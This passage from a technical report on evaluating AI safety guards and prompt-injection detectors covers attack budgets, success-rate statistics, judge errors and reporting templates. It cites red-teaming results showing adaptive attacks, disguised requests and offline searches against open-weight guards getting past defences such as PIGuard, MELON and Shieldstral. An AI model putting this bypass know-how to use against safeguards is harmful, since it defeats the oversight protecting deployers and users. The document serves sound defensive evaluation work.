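These units don't convert at a fixed rate. In *AttriGuard*, He, Zhu and colleagues (2026) allowed 200 queries per test case when they attacked several defences against prompt injection. One GCG run uses 1,280 times as many, but that doesn't make it 1,280 times as strong, because a GCG candidate typically changes a single token, whereas a language model can try a new idea with every variant.

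Computation gives a different ratio. As a rule of thumb, running text through a language model takes two floating-point operations per parameter per token. Take an invented guard with 8 billion parameters, prompts of 200 tokens, and an attacking model with 100 billion parameters that writes 1,000 tokens, including its reasoning, for each variant. The costs of scoring one prompt and of writing one variant are

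$$2 \times (8 \times 10^{9}) \times 200 = 3.2 \times 10^{12}, \qquad 2 \times 10^{11} \times 1{,}000 = 2 \times 10^{14}$$

GCG's 256,000 evaluations then take about 8.2 × 10¹⁷ operations, and writing and scoring 200 variants takes about 4.1 × 10¹⁶. GCG therefore uses about 20 times as much computation. Counting only guard queries would put the ratio at 1,280, because it would leave out nearly all the computation in the variant attack.

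The amount of work in one query can vary widely. He and colleagues count a complete run of an AI agent on a task as one query. In a separate timing test with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a run took 6.7 seconds on average with the detector PIGuard and 32.4 seconds with AttriGuard, the paper's own defence. AttriGuard reruns the agent's decisions to check whether outside text caused them. At those speeds, 200 queries would take about 22 minutes against PIGuard and 108 minutes against AttriGuard.

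Prize money is a poor guide to the cost of an attack, because most people who compete for it win nothing. Nasr and colleagues offered $20,000 to 500 or more participants, which comes to at most $40 each. The contest also rewarded short prompts, so participants spent some of their effort shortening attacks that already worked.

### How success grows with repeated attempts

Suppose each attempt on a request succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so the chance of at least one success is

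$$P(k) = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p = 2%, an attacker who makes 100 attempts at a request succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. A guard that blocks 98% of attacks in a test with one attempt per request can therefore fail on most requests when the attacker makes 100 attempts at each.

The calculation assumes that every request is equally hard. Suppose instead that half the requests have p = 4% and the other half have p = 0, perhaps because the guard recognises those topics however the attacker words them. The average for one attempt is still 2%, but after 100 attempts the success rate is

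$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - 0.96^{100}\right) + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 0 \approx 49\%$$

| Attempts per request | Every request at 2% | Half at 4%, half at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 18% | 17% |
| 100 | 87% | 49% |
| 1,000 | Nearly 100% | 50% |

A test with 10 attempts could hardly tell these two guards apart, although one eventually fails on everything and the other on half. Differences between requests can only pull the result down. Because (1 − p)ᵏ is a convex function of p, the average over requests satisfies

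$$\mathbb{E}\left[1-(1-p)^k\right] \le 1-(1-\bar{p})^k$$

where p̄ is the average of p. The one-attempt rate thus gives a ceiling for the success rate after k independent attempts, but not the rate itself. To find that, an evaluator has to measure success at several budgets and plot the curve.

A request may still be vulnerable even if every attempt in the budget fails. If 200 independent attempts all fail, the chance p that a single attempt succeeds could be as high as 1.5%, since at that rate 200 failures in a row would happen about 1 time in 20. An attacker with 2,000 attempts would be almost certain to succeed at that rate.

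### Measured curves

Most automated attacks learn from their earlier attempts, so the formula doesn't apply to them directly. *ContextualJailbreak* (Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues, 2026) tested such an attack on four open chat models, using 50 harmful requests. None of the models were guards, but the results show how much the budget can matter. A judge model scored each reply from 0 to 5, where 4 means nearly complete harmful instructions and 5 means a detailed guide that a novice could follow. Each cell below gives the share of requests that scored at least 4, then the share that scored 5.

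| Chat model | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 100% / 62% | 100% / 88% | 100% / 94% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 96% / 36% | 100% / 68% | 100% / 90% |
| gpt-oss 20B | 76% / 48% | 96% / 78% | 100% / 90% |
| gpt-oss 120B | 40% / 28% | 74% / 46% | 90% / 72% |

After 10 attempts, gpt-oss 120B looks far more robust than Qwen3 8B, but after 100 the gap at the lower standard is only 10 points. At the stricter standard, Llama 3.1 70B does better than gpt-oss 20B after 10 attempts (36% against 48%), but the two are level by 100.

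If every attempt on gpt-oss 120B had the same independent chance of success, a 40% success rate after 10 attempts would imply 92% after 50 and over 99% after 100. The measured rates are 74% and 90%. The test used only 50 requests, so chance could explain part of the shortfall. But some requests are probably much harder than others, and this probably lowers the later success rates more than learning from earlier attempts raises them.

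For gpt-oss 120B at the stricter standard, success rose by 18 points between 10 and 50 attempts and by 26 points between 50 and 100, although Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues say that attempts beyond 50 bring limited benefit. Success was still rising steeply when the budget ended at 100 attempts, so the 72% reached there is a poor estimate of where it would level off.

He et al. checked for this problem by extending their test from 200 queries to 500 on 61 sampled cases, with Gemini 2.5 as the agent's model.

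| Defence | Success within 200 queries | Success within 500 queries | Median queries per success, 500 limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MELON | 82.0% | 90.2% | 15 |
| PIGuard | 52.5% | 57.4% | 5 |
| PromptArmor | 29.5% | 31.1% | 25 |
| AttriGuard | 6.6% | 6.6% | 6.5 |

The extra 300 queries broke five more cases for MELON, three for PIGuard, one for PromptArmor and none for AttriGuard. He and colleagues conclude that AttriGuard's low rate isn't due to an insufficient budget. The evidence only partly supports this. None of the 57 AttriGuard cases that had survived 200 queries broke, but a search that could break 5% of such cases would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of breaking none of the 57. The search is also adapted from the one by Nasr and colleagues, which tends to level off early, so it would have been better to use the extra queries for several fresh searches per case.

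AttriGuard's four failures look much like those of the invented guard with two kinds of request. In all four, the attacker wanted the agent to visit a particular website, a step the agent could easily mistake for a useful part of the user's task. The attack usually succeeded in these cases within a few queries and failed in the rest. The last column can therefore mislead, because its medians cover only successful attacks. They make AttriGuard appear easier to break than PromptArmor, although the attack broke AttriGuard in far fewer cases.

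*Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) tests very small budgets of one, three or five attempts per request. The attacks come from a fixed library of 30 known jailbreak methods, so none of them targets the guard. Part of the study varies the defence in front of GPT-5.2. Backtranslation tries to recover the intent behind a prompt, SmoothLLM checks perturbed copies of the prompt, and Llama Guard classifies it. The table compares two ways of choosing which attacks to try first. One ranks attacks by their past success rates. The other has a language model rank them for each request and adjusts the ranking based on what worked on earlier requests.

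| Defence | By past success: 1, 3 and 5 attempts | With ranking and feedback: 1, 3 and 5 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36%, 69%, 77% | 44%, 74%, 80% |
| Backtranslation | 12%, 50%, 62% | 39%, 66%, 67% |
| SmoothLLM | 27%, 41%, 51% | 28%, 51%, 55% |
| Llama Guard | 3%, 19%, 19% | 14%, 33%, 35% |

When the attacks ran in order of their past success rates, the success rate against Llama Guard stayed at 19% from three attempts to five, and an evaluator might have taken that for the limit. A better order raised it to 35% with the same library and number of attempts. The top attack in the old ranking fell out of the top ten once Llama Guard was in place, so that ranking was out of date.

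If attacks are tried in a poor order, a model with no guard can look as robust as a guarded one. When the scheduler had no past success rates and chose attacks at random, five attempts succeeded on only 19% of requests against GPT-5.2 with no guardrail, the same figure as for Llama Guard under the old ranking. An evaluator who reports "five attempts" therefore needs to say how they were chosen. The count also leaves out the trials needed to rank the attacks, which number 1,500 for 30 attacks on 50 requests. In addition, the version with feedback uses what it learned from earlier test requests on later ones.

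### Human hours as a budget

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on how much effort people put into attacking a guard. Its Constitutional Classifiers check prompts and replies, and are trained on examples that a language model generates from written rules. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (*Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025) invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning a single strategy that gets detailed answers to nearly all harmful questions in a field. The test used ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

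Sharma and colleagues estimated participants' total effort from usage logs, calibrated against participants' own reports. Their mean estimate is 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417, so the "over 3,000 hours" in the paper's summary is cautious. No submission got answers to all ten questions that were at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. One appeared to because a software fault let through up to 128 tokens after the guard flagged the reply.

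This is strong evidence about a demanding kind of attack, but participants did extract some harmful information, so the guard didn't block every request. The total is also a poor guide to how long any one person persisted. It averages about 12 hours per person invited, and hundreds of people who each stop after a day or two could easily miss a jailbreak that takes one person 100 hours of continuous work. The prototype also refused far more harmless requests than later versions, so the result applies only to the guard as it was then set.

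Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested later versions in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They set the first three systems to flag about 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations, and asked participants for a strategy that worked on eight questions. They call an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it gets more than five of the eight questions answered with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

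| System | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate guards for prompts and replies | 695,000 | 13 | 4, after 27 hours on average |
| One guard that reads each reply with its prompt | 226,000 | 2 | 1, after 100 hours |
| A cheap guard that refers suspicious exchanges to a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | None in the bounty programme |

The system in the first row has the same basic design as the prototype that withstood over 3,000 hours of testing. Its much lower refusal rate is a likely reason that participants could break it in 27 hours, although the underlying models and the questions had also changed. Like any other robustness claim, a claim about hours of testing should include a false positive rate.

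The gain from the single guard in the second row is uncertain. At the first system's rate, 226,000 queries would have produced about four high-risk vulnerabilities, and a count of two or fewer would happen by chance about one time in five. They would also have produced 1.3 universal jailbreaks on average. Participants found one, so the increase from 27 hours to 100 is based on a single discovery.

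The third system shows how much the result depends on who spends the hours. Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak, but experts working outside it did, with substantial effort and automated tools. Cunningham and colleagues then built a final system that also uses the chat model's internal signals, and over 1,700 hours of attacks on it produced no universal jailbreak. We can't tell from the total hours whether the outside experts would have broken it too. An evaluator who uses hours as a budget should record the longest effort by one person or team, their experience and their tools, along with the total.

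### Whether to cap the budget

Nasr and colleagues want to know whether a defence can be broken, not how hard it is to break. They accept a defence if breaking it would take more computation than any existing technology can supply, as with good encryption. They don't accept one that fails after 24 hours of computation on a GPU cluster, so they think an evaluation shouldn't artificially restrict the attacker's computing power. Their own search had a limit, but they count any successful attack against the defence, however much computation it took.

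Anthropic's researchers assume that no defence is perfectly robust. A defence can make attacks take more effort, but a deployer also has to limit refusals and computing costs. Sharma and colleagues focus on universal jailbreaks because a non-expert who wants to make a weapon needs reliable answers to many questions and can't check them. If finding a universal jailbreak takes an expert 100 hours, many would-be attackers will never manage it. The attack may also make the model's answers less accurate, a loss that the usual units of attack budget don't include. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks that split up the request and disguise the reply, and Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of hard science questions fell from 74% to 32% with one and 49% with the other.

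Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that detectors are useful against unsophisticated attackers. The disagreement is over whether making attacks take more money or time counts as robustness. That depends on how much more they take and how often an attacker must spend it. In the scheduling study, an attacker who tried attacks in order of past success spent about 4,600 tokens per success against GPT-5.2 alone and about 70,000 with Llama Guard in front. That is a fifteenfold increase, but at an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, it raises the cost per success only from about 5 cents to 70 cents. A universal jailbreak may take 100 hours to find, but once someone shares it, others can use it with almost no effort until the deployer fixes the guard.

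An uncapped attack budget is the right choice for a developer who wants to call an open-weight guard robust, or a researcher who claims that a new defence works. When the weights are public, any cap reflects the evaluator's resources rather than the attacker's. An uncapped budget also suits a deployer for whom a single successful attack would be catastrophic.

A deployer choosing between guards for a hosted chatbot has better reason to use a cap, provided the cap reflects the service's own limits. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues point out that limiting attempts can protect stronger models considerably. Suppose a company bans an account after five flagged prompts, and each attempt has a 2% chance of success. The attacker succeeds with about 10% of accounts and so needs around ten on average, which may be enough to deter casual misuse. But if the company uses an open guard without changing its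 weights, the attacker can search for a working prompt on their own copy and open an account only after finding one, so the ban limits attempts on the chat model but does little to protect the guard.

Harbour's weights are public, so its limit of 20,000 variants depends only on the evaluator's resources. The evaluator should record the query at which each request first succeeds, because one set of runs then yields the success rate at 20, 200, 2,000 and 20,000 variants. If those rates were 4%, 11%, 19% and 27%, Harbour would meet its claim of fewer than 30% in this sample, but a buyer could see that an attacker with ten times the budget would probably exceed 30%.

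## Reporting attack success rates so that they can be compared

In the invented test, Harbour's rate of 27% means that at least one variant got through for 27 of every 100 requests. The evaluator could also report the same results as 26%, by leaving out the few requests that Harbour missed without an attack, or as far below 1%, by counting every variant as a separate attempt. All three figures would be accurate, but a buyer could not tell which of two guards resists attacks better if their rates were calculated in different ways.

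### Four bypass rates for one guard

*Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text* reports four bypass rates for Shieldstral 3B, an open guard from Mistral AI, all measured with the same weights and the same threshold of 0.5.

| Bypass rate | Requests | Score that counts as flagged | Choice of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 75 from AdvBench | Above 0.9 | One attack with fixed wording |
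| 70.9% | 300 from six public sources | At least 0.5 | One type of attack, with wording drawn from a pool |
| 99.2% | The same 300 | At least 0.5 | The most successful of 52 types, picked after the results were in |
| 75.0% | 297 test requests | At least 0.5 | An average over types and wordings kept out of the training of a hardened version |

The 100% comes from the narrowest test, which used one source of requests and one wording. Its stricter flagging rule should have made the attack harder, because it excludes requests that score between 0.5 and 0.9, whose scores need to drop only slightly to fall below the threshold. The drop to 70.9% therefore probably comes from the more varied requests, the changing wording, or both. The evaluator changed both at once, so these two figures don't show how much each contributed.

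The attack success rates of 70.9% and 99.2% differ only because of the choice of attack. The higher rate applies to an attacker who already knows which of the 52 types works best on this guard. A different type, which the study chose before running the test, reached 71.7%. The baseline for the hardened version is 75.0%, which is an average over strong and weak attacks.

The study also ran two searches that tailor the attack to each request, which these figures don't cover. Both were run on 50 flagged requests, and each got all 50 past the original guard. For a guard with public weights, this is the most relevant of the five results, although it has the smallest sample.

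The bypass rate also depends on the threshold. If the deployer had set it at 0.1, the same 75 attacked requests would have given a bypass rate of 84% instead of 100%. A threshold of 0.1 would probably also flag more harmless texts than the 6.7% that Shieldstral flagged at 0.5, so a report of the 84% should include the false positive rate at 0.1.

### Which requests go in the denominator

The benchmark behind the 70.9% started with 600 harmful requests, of which Shieldstral flagged only 300 when nobody altered them. The attack got the equivalent of about 213 of those 300 past the guard, which an evaluator could report in three ways:

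$$\frac{213}{300} = 71\%, \qquad \frac{213}{600} = 35.5\%, \qquad \frac{300 + 213}{600} = 85.5\%$$

The first is the bypass rate, and the third is the miss rate under attack. The second is misleading because it counts the 300 requests that the guard missed even without an attack as failed attacks.

The choice of denominator can reverse a ranking. The same study attacked ShieldGemma 2B and Qwen3Guard 0.6B with one type of attack, adapted to each guard. The third row below is calculated from the first two.

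| | ShieldGemma 2B | Qwen3Guard 0.6B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests flagged unaltered | 168 of 600 | 536 of 600 |
| Bypass rate | 73.6% | 81.7% |
| All harmful requests let through under attack | 92.6% | 83.7% |
| Harmless texts flagged | 2.8% | 27.8% |

ShieldGemma has the better bypass rate, but Qwen3Guard lets fewer harmful requests through. Qwen3Guard also flags about ten times as many harmless texts, so even the third row doesn't show which guard is better. A fair comparison would first set the thresholds so that both guards flag the same share of harmless texts.

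### One attempt, one attack or any attack

Chouldechova and colleagues point out that an attack success rate usually counts requests rather than attacks. Papers differ in how they turn many attempts at a request into a single success or failure. Suppose an evaluator tries three attacks on four requests, with these invented results.

| | Request 1 | Request 2 | Request 3 | Request 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
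| Attack A | Cleared | Cleared | Flagged | Flagged |
| Attack B | Flagged | Flagged | Cleared | Flagged |
| Attack C | Cleared | Flagged | Flagged | Flagged |

Four of the 12 attempts succeeded, or 33%. The best single attack, A, succeeded on 50% of the requests. At least one attack succeeded on 75% of them. The three rates always come in this order. If y is 1 when attack f works on request i and 0 when it doesn't, then for F attacks and n requests

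$$\frac{1}{nF}\sum_{i,f} y_{if} \;\le\; \max_f \frac{1}{n}\sum_i y_{if} \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \max_f y_{if}$$

The last expression is the per-request worst case. Readers can't rely on a paper's label to know which rate it uses. Chouldechova and colleagues found that one jailbreak study used "Top-1" for the second rate and another used it for the third.

The success rate per submission can be far lower than the rate per challenge. In the competition that Nasr and colleagues ran, 0.4% of submissions succeeded against one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro protected by MELON, but the success rate per challenge was 100%.

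Chouldechova and colleagues found the same mismatch in a comparison of two attacks on Llama 2 13B. Huang and colleagues had reported success rates of 89% for their own method and 31% for GCG. Their method changes the settings that control how randomly a chat model picks its words. It drew 392 responses to each request, eight at each of 49 settings, and a scoring model picked the most promising one. GCG got one response per request. If each response had a 1% chance of being harmful, 392 independent responses would include at least one harmful response about 98% of the time.

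To find out how much the settings mattered, Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 49 responses at each of the 49 settings, for 100 requests to two Llama 2 models. The success rate for a single response stayed at about 20% except at the highest temperatures, where word choice is most random. But the share of requests with at least one success in 49 responses rose with temperature. More randomness lowered the chance of success for many requests but raised it slightly above zero for others, and even a small chance often produces at least one success in 49 attempts. The method's reported advantage came largely from combining random settings with many attempts.

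They also sent 160 plain requests, with no jailbreak, to Llama 2 7B 50 times each at a very high temperature. At least one response counted as harmful for 83% of the requests. In an earlier study that allowed about 50 attempts per request, the best of 17 jailbreak methods reached 88% on this model, and most of the others stayed below 60%. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different judges, but a sophisticated attack's success rate is very weak evidence of its effectiveness if it doesn't clearly exceed the rate from plain repetition. Plain repetition is therefore a useful baseline for any end-to-end test in which the chat model's replies vary.

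### Who judges success

Even a guard-only test needs a rule for reading the verdict. Under some attacks, gpt-oss-safeguard returned several verdicts for one text. *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text* counted such a text as flagged if any of the verdicts was unsafe. Reading only the last verdict would have raised the bypass rates of two attack types from about 3% to about 90%. The test should use the same rule as the deployer's software, and the report should state it.

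Somebody also has to decide whether a variant still makes the harmful request or, in an end-to-end test, whether the reply is harmful. Evaluators usually give this job to an automated judge. Chouldechova and colleagues show what its errors do to the result. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. For one attempt per request, the expected reported rate is

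$$\text{reported rate} = \text{TPR} \times \alpha + \text{FPR} \times (1 - \alpha)$$

In their example, attacks on two systems truly succeed 50% of the time, and the judge is right about 80% of the replies from each. Yet the expected reported rates are 60% and 46%. Those numbers imply a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30 on the first system, and 0.76 and 0.16 on the second:

$$0.90 \times 0.5 + 0.30 \times 0.5 = 0.60, \qquad 0.76 \times 0.5 + 0.16 \times 0.5 = 0.46$$

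A reader would think the second system safer, when the judge merely makes different mistakes on it. If people have labelled a sample of the replies, the evaluator can estimate both error rates and solve for the true rate:

$$\alpha = \frac{\text{reported rate} - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}$$

The labelled sample must come from the same system and attack, since a judge's errors can differ between systems and attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreak study in which Claude Haiku looked safer than Claude 3.5 Sonnet under a rule-based judge (success rates of 24% and 40%) but less safe under a ChatGPT judge (64% and 36%).

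*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared automated judges with human labels on 596 replies. A classifier trained for the job had a precision of 0.835 and a recall of 0.974, so it would report about 117 successes for every 100 real ones. Three general chat models acting as judges had recalls between 0.06 and 0.65, and the worst would report only 6 or 7 successes for every 100 real ones. The paper recommends publishing the judge's precision and recall, along with a success rate corrected for precision. That correction removes false successes but doesn't restore the ones the judge missed, so for a judge with low recall it would move the reported rate further from the true one.

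Nasr and colleagues warn that automated judges are classifiers too, and that attackers can fool them in the same way that they fool guards. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* tested this by putting harmless framing around harmful replies without changing the harmful text. The framing reversed the chat-model judges' verdicts 57% to 100% of the time, depending on the judge.

The opposite error, counting a failed attempt as a success, becomes more likely as the budget grows. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) points out that attacks that generate many candidates can accumulate false positives from the judge. If a judge wrongly counts 1% of failed replies as successes, and its errors are independent, 100 failed attempts have about a 63% chance of producing at least one false success. Checking successes by hand therefore matters most when the budget is large. Checking only disputed results isn't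 enough. In Nasr and colleagues' competition, the automatic check sometimes failed, and human judges reviewed the submissions that participants appealed. This was fair to the participants, but they presumably rarely appealed when a failed attempt was counted as a success.

### How uncertain the rate is

An attack that fails on all 50 requests in a test has a measured success rate of 0%, but the true rate could be about 7%. This figure comes from the Wilson interval, which works well for small samples and for rates near 0% or 100%. For a measured rate p̂ on n requests, the 95% interval is

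$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

With no successes, the lower end of the interval is zero and the upper end is z²/(n + z²). That gives 7.1% for 50 requests and 1.3% for 300, so "0%" is a much stronger result in the larger test. By the same formula, the searches that beat Shieldstral on all 50 requests support a true success rate of at least 93%.

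The n in the formula should be the number of requests, not attempts. Suppose an evaluator makes 20 attempts at each of 50 requests, and half of all attempts succeed. Treating the attempts as 1,000 independent results gives a margin of about 3 points either way. But if some requests always succeed and others never do, the test contains only 50 independent results, and the margin is about 13 points.

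Picking the best attack after seeing the results also tends to overstate its success rate. If 52 types of attack all have a true success rate of 50%, and each is tested on 50 requests with independent results, the highest measured rate will on average be about 66%. Luck explains little of Shieldstral's 99.2%, because the sample was larger and the rate was close to 100%, but the published interval of 98.2% to 100% does not account for the selection. An evaluator can avoid this problem by using one half of the requests to choose the attack and reporting its success rate on the other half.

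These intervals account only for chance in which requests were included in the test. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 30 published jailbreak attacks on chat models and ran them under settings matched as closely as possible to the original papers. The new success rates were on average only 0.26 percentage points higher than the published ones, but the average absolute gap was 5.7 points, and individual results ranged from 16 points lower to 20 points higher. Fang and colleagues also did another round of repairs on some attacks that fell more than 10 points short, but not on attacks that overshot, so the gaps are probably larger when attacks are rebuilt without such repairs. A difference of five points between guards tested in different papers is therefore weak evidence that one is more robust.

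Attacks that involve chance also need repeated runs, and the report should give the result of each. An evaluator who publishes only the best of three runs has in effect tripled the budget. The evaluator can combine the successes from all three runs if the stated budget covers all three.

### A reporting template

Chouldechova and colleagues note that these problems often cannot be corrected afterwards unless the evaluator kept very detailed records. The most useful supplement to a headline figure is therefore a file with one line per request, giving the score for the unaltered request, the lowest score under each attack, the query at which the attack first succeeded, and the judge's decision. Readers can then calculate whichever rate they need.

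The template below applies to Harbour, whose goals and success criterion appear in the earlier claim. All details and figures in the template are invented.

| Item | Harbour evaluation (invented) |
|---|---|
| Guard version | Harbour 1.0 with its public weights and no fine-tuning |
| Prompt template | The developer's own template and policy, with no text cut off |
| Threshold | 0.40, fixed before the attack |
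| False positive rate | 75 of 5,000 harmless user messages, or 1.5% (95% interval 1.2–1.9%) |
| Attacker access | Weights, scores and policy |
| Budget | 20,000 scored variants per request, including stored jailbreaks |
| Choice of attack | The evaluator tuned the search on 50 other requests before the test |
| Denominator | All 300 harmful requests. Harbour missed 6 unaltered, and the attacks cleared 75 of the other 294, a bypass rate of 26% |
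| Aggregation | A request counts as a success if any variant of it succeeds |
| Judge | Two reviewers read every winning variant without seeing Harbour's verdict, and both must agree that it makes the original request |
| Per-request worst case | 81 of 300, or 27%, with all attacks combined. The search alone reached 24% and the stored jailbreaks 7% |
| Interval | 22–32% for the 27%, by Wilson's method over requests |
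| Repeated runs | A second run on 60 of the requests succeeded on 15, compared with 17 in the first |

Harbour's developer claimed that an attacker would succeed on fewer than 30% of requests. The measured rate of 27% is below that limit, but the interval extends to 32%, so the test doesn't establish the claim. If the success rate stayed at 27%, the evaluator would need about 900 requests to bring the top of the interval down to 30%.

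## What the same detectors score under fixed and adaptive tests

Harbour's results are invented, but three studies give rates for real detectors under both fixed and adaptive tests. Nasr and colleagues tested four detectors of prompt injection, and He and colleagues compared their own defence against prompt injection, AttriGuard, with other defences. In both studies, an attack succeeds when an AI agent carries out a task that the attacker planted in material the agent reads. The third, *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text*, gives bypass rates for the guard model Shieldstral.

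| Detector | Study | Cases | What the attacker sees | Budget per case | Fixed attacks that succeed | Adaptive attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI | Nasr and colleagues | Up to 80 | Detector's score and verdict | 800 queries | 15% | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Nasr and colleagues | 80 | Detector's score and verdict | 800 queries | 26% | 94% |
| Model Armor | Nasr and colleagues | 80 | Detector's score and verdict | 800 queries | 28% | 90% |
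| PIGuard | Nasr and colleagues | 80 | Detector's score and verdict | 800 queries | 0% | 71% |
| PIGuard | He and colleagues | 61 | Design of the defence and its internal signals | 200 queries | 4.9% | 52.5% |
| MELON | He and colleagues | 3,528 fixed, 61 adaptive | Design of the defence and its internal signals | 200 queries | 0.3% | 82.0% |
| PromptArmor | He and colleagues | 3,528 fixed, 61 adaptive | Design of the defence and its internal signals | 200 queries | 0.5% | 29.5% |
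| AttriGuard | He and colleagues | 3,528 fixed, 61 adaptive | Design of the defence and its internal signals | 200 queries | 0% | 6.6% |
| Shieldstral 3B, original | *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text* | 297 fixed, 50 adaptive | Guard's score | 300 guard calls | 75.0% | 100% |
| Shieldstral 3B, retrained | *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text* | 292 fixed, 50 adaptive | Guard's score | 300 guard calls | 0.8–1.6% | 94% |

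In the first eight rows, the agent ran on a version of Google's Gemini 2.5. The 3,528 fixed cases come from a larger test in which He and colleagues tried four stored attack templates on 882 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal.

That larger test would have misled anyone choosing between MELON, PIGuard and PromptArmor, which has a language model delete planted instructions before the agent reads the text. Of the 3,528 stored attacks, 9 succeeded against MELON, 19 against PromptArmor and 30 against PIGuard. But under the adaptive attack, MELON did worst of the three and PromptArmor did best. Nasr and colleagues also tested MELON with Gemini 2.5 Pro. A fixed attack never succeeded, but their search succeeded 89% of the time.

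### Four detectors of prompt injection

Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and PIGuard are small classifiers trained on harmless prompts and known attacks. Model Armor is a proprietary Google service. Nasr and colleagues put each one in front of an agent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of tasks such as managing a calendar or booking travel. Their fixed test used a single template that comes with the benchmark.

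The rise from 15% to 90% for Protect AI is not all due to the detector. With no detector, the fixed template succeeded in 30% of cases and the search in 100%, so the stronger attack also worked better on the agent itself. To separate the two effects, we can compare each rate with the rate for the undefended agent:

$$\text{share stopped} = 1 - \frac{\text{success rate with the detector}}{\text{success rate without it}}$$

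| Detector | Fixed attacks stopped | Adaptive attacks stopped | Harmless tasks the agent completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 74% |
| Protect AI | 50% | 10% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 13% | 6% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 7% | 10% | 59% |
| PIGuard | 100% | 29% | 39% |

Only PIGuard followed the familiar pattern of looking perfect on fixed attacks and then failing against an adaptive search. Protect AI's detector was mediocre on the fixed attacks and poor against the adaptive ones. PromptGuard and Model Armor stopped hardly any of the fixed attacks, so a buyer could have rejected them without running an adaptive test.

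PIGuard was partly successful against the attacks, but it also reduced the share of harmless tasks the agent completed from 74% to 39%. PromptGuard barely affected either the agent's work or the attacks. Nasr and colleagues doubt that the more effective detectors would keep their small advantage at a false positive rate that users would accept. Nobody has compared the four detectors at the same false positive rate, so the table doesn't show which is best.

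The fixed rates depend heavily on the choice of template. In He and colleagues' larger test, PromptGuard let through 0.5% of attacks with one template and 19.8% with another. The first template succeeded only 0.2% of the time against an agent with no defence. A developer could therefore have tested PromptGuard with that template and published an attack success rate of 0.5%, even though the detector had contributed nothing.

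There are three reasons not to apply the four detectors' rates directly to guard models. The detectors look for planted instructions, not harmful requests. The success rates are end-to-end, so they also reflect the agent's own resistance. Google can also change Model Armor at any time, which makes that result hard for outsiders to repeat.

The four detectors were tested on the same benchmark, unlike the twelve defences in the full study, which Nasr and colleagues tested on different benchmarks and warn against ranking. Even so, Nasr and colleagues left out some of the attacker's goals for Protect AI, because the attacker wanted a secret that the detector wrongly flagged as an attack and removed. This may be why the search did slightly better against GPT-5 Mini with Protect AI's detector than without it (81% compared with 75%), though the difference could also be chance. The Wilson interval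 is 61–80% for 71% of 80 cases and 81–95% for 90%, so PIGuard's lead over the others is probably real.

Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks also got past combinations of guardrails, and McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues showed in *STACK* (2025) that pipelines with several safeguards are vulnerable.

### Five guards on texts that all of them had flagged

Kang and colleagues tested guards that judge harmful content, using the five strongest of the 19 guards in their Poly-Guard study. They kept only the harmful texts that all five flagged, so every guard started with a miss rate of 0%. They then tested the guards on versions of those texts with optimised additions.

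| Guard | Lowest bypass rate in any field | Highest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 3.6% (finance) | 35.6% (data protection law) | 19.8% |
| LLM Guard, using GPT-4o | 33.2% (finance) | 99.1% (data protection law) | 64.5% |
| NVIDIA's Aegis Defensive | 42.0% (finance) | 89.2% (education) | 67.7% |
| OpenSafetyLab's MDJudge 2 | 52.9% (law) | 97.0% (code) | 77.6% |
| Granite Guardian 5B | 67.4% (EU AI Act) | 99.7% (education) | 92.8% |

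The results don't separate the additions by which guard they were developed against, so WildGuard's low rate might mean that it resists this kind of attack or that the additions suited the other guards better.

The finance texts offer the clearest comparison. On the unaltered texts, WildGuard and Granite Guardian 5B performed similarly, with F1 scores of 86.5% and 85.0% and recall of 77.1% and 74.3%. These figures imply that each flagged roughly 1% or less of the harmless texts. The optimised additions got 3.6% of the flagged texts past WildGuard and 84.2% past Granite Guardian, a difference an evaluator could not have seen from the fixed results alone.

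If those bypass rates held for every harmful finance text that each guard flagged, the miss rates under attack would be

$$22.9\% + 77.1\% \times 0.036 \approx 26\%, \qquad 25.7\% + 74.3\% \times 0.842 \approx 88\%$$

for WildGuard and Granite Guardian respectively. Both are probably underestimates, because texts that five guards all recognise as harmful are likely to be the more obvious ones. The calculation also shows where WildGuard's problem lies in this field. Nearly all its misses are texts that it would have cleared without any attack.

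WildGuard's advantage may not extend to other kinds of attack. It missed most of the requests that Zhang and colleagues disguised as code or formal logic, and it did much worse on Young's new prompts than on public ones. An attacker who finds that adding text doesn't work can try disguising the request instead.

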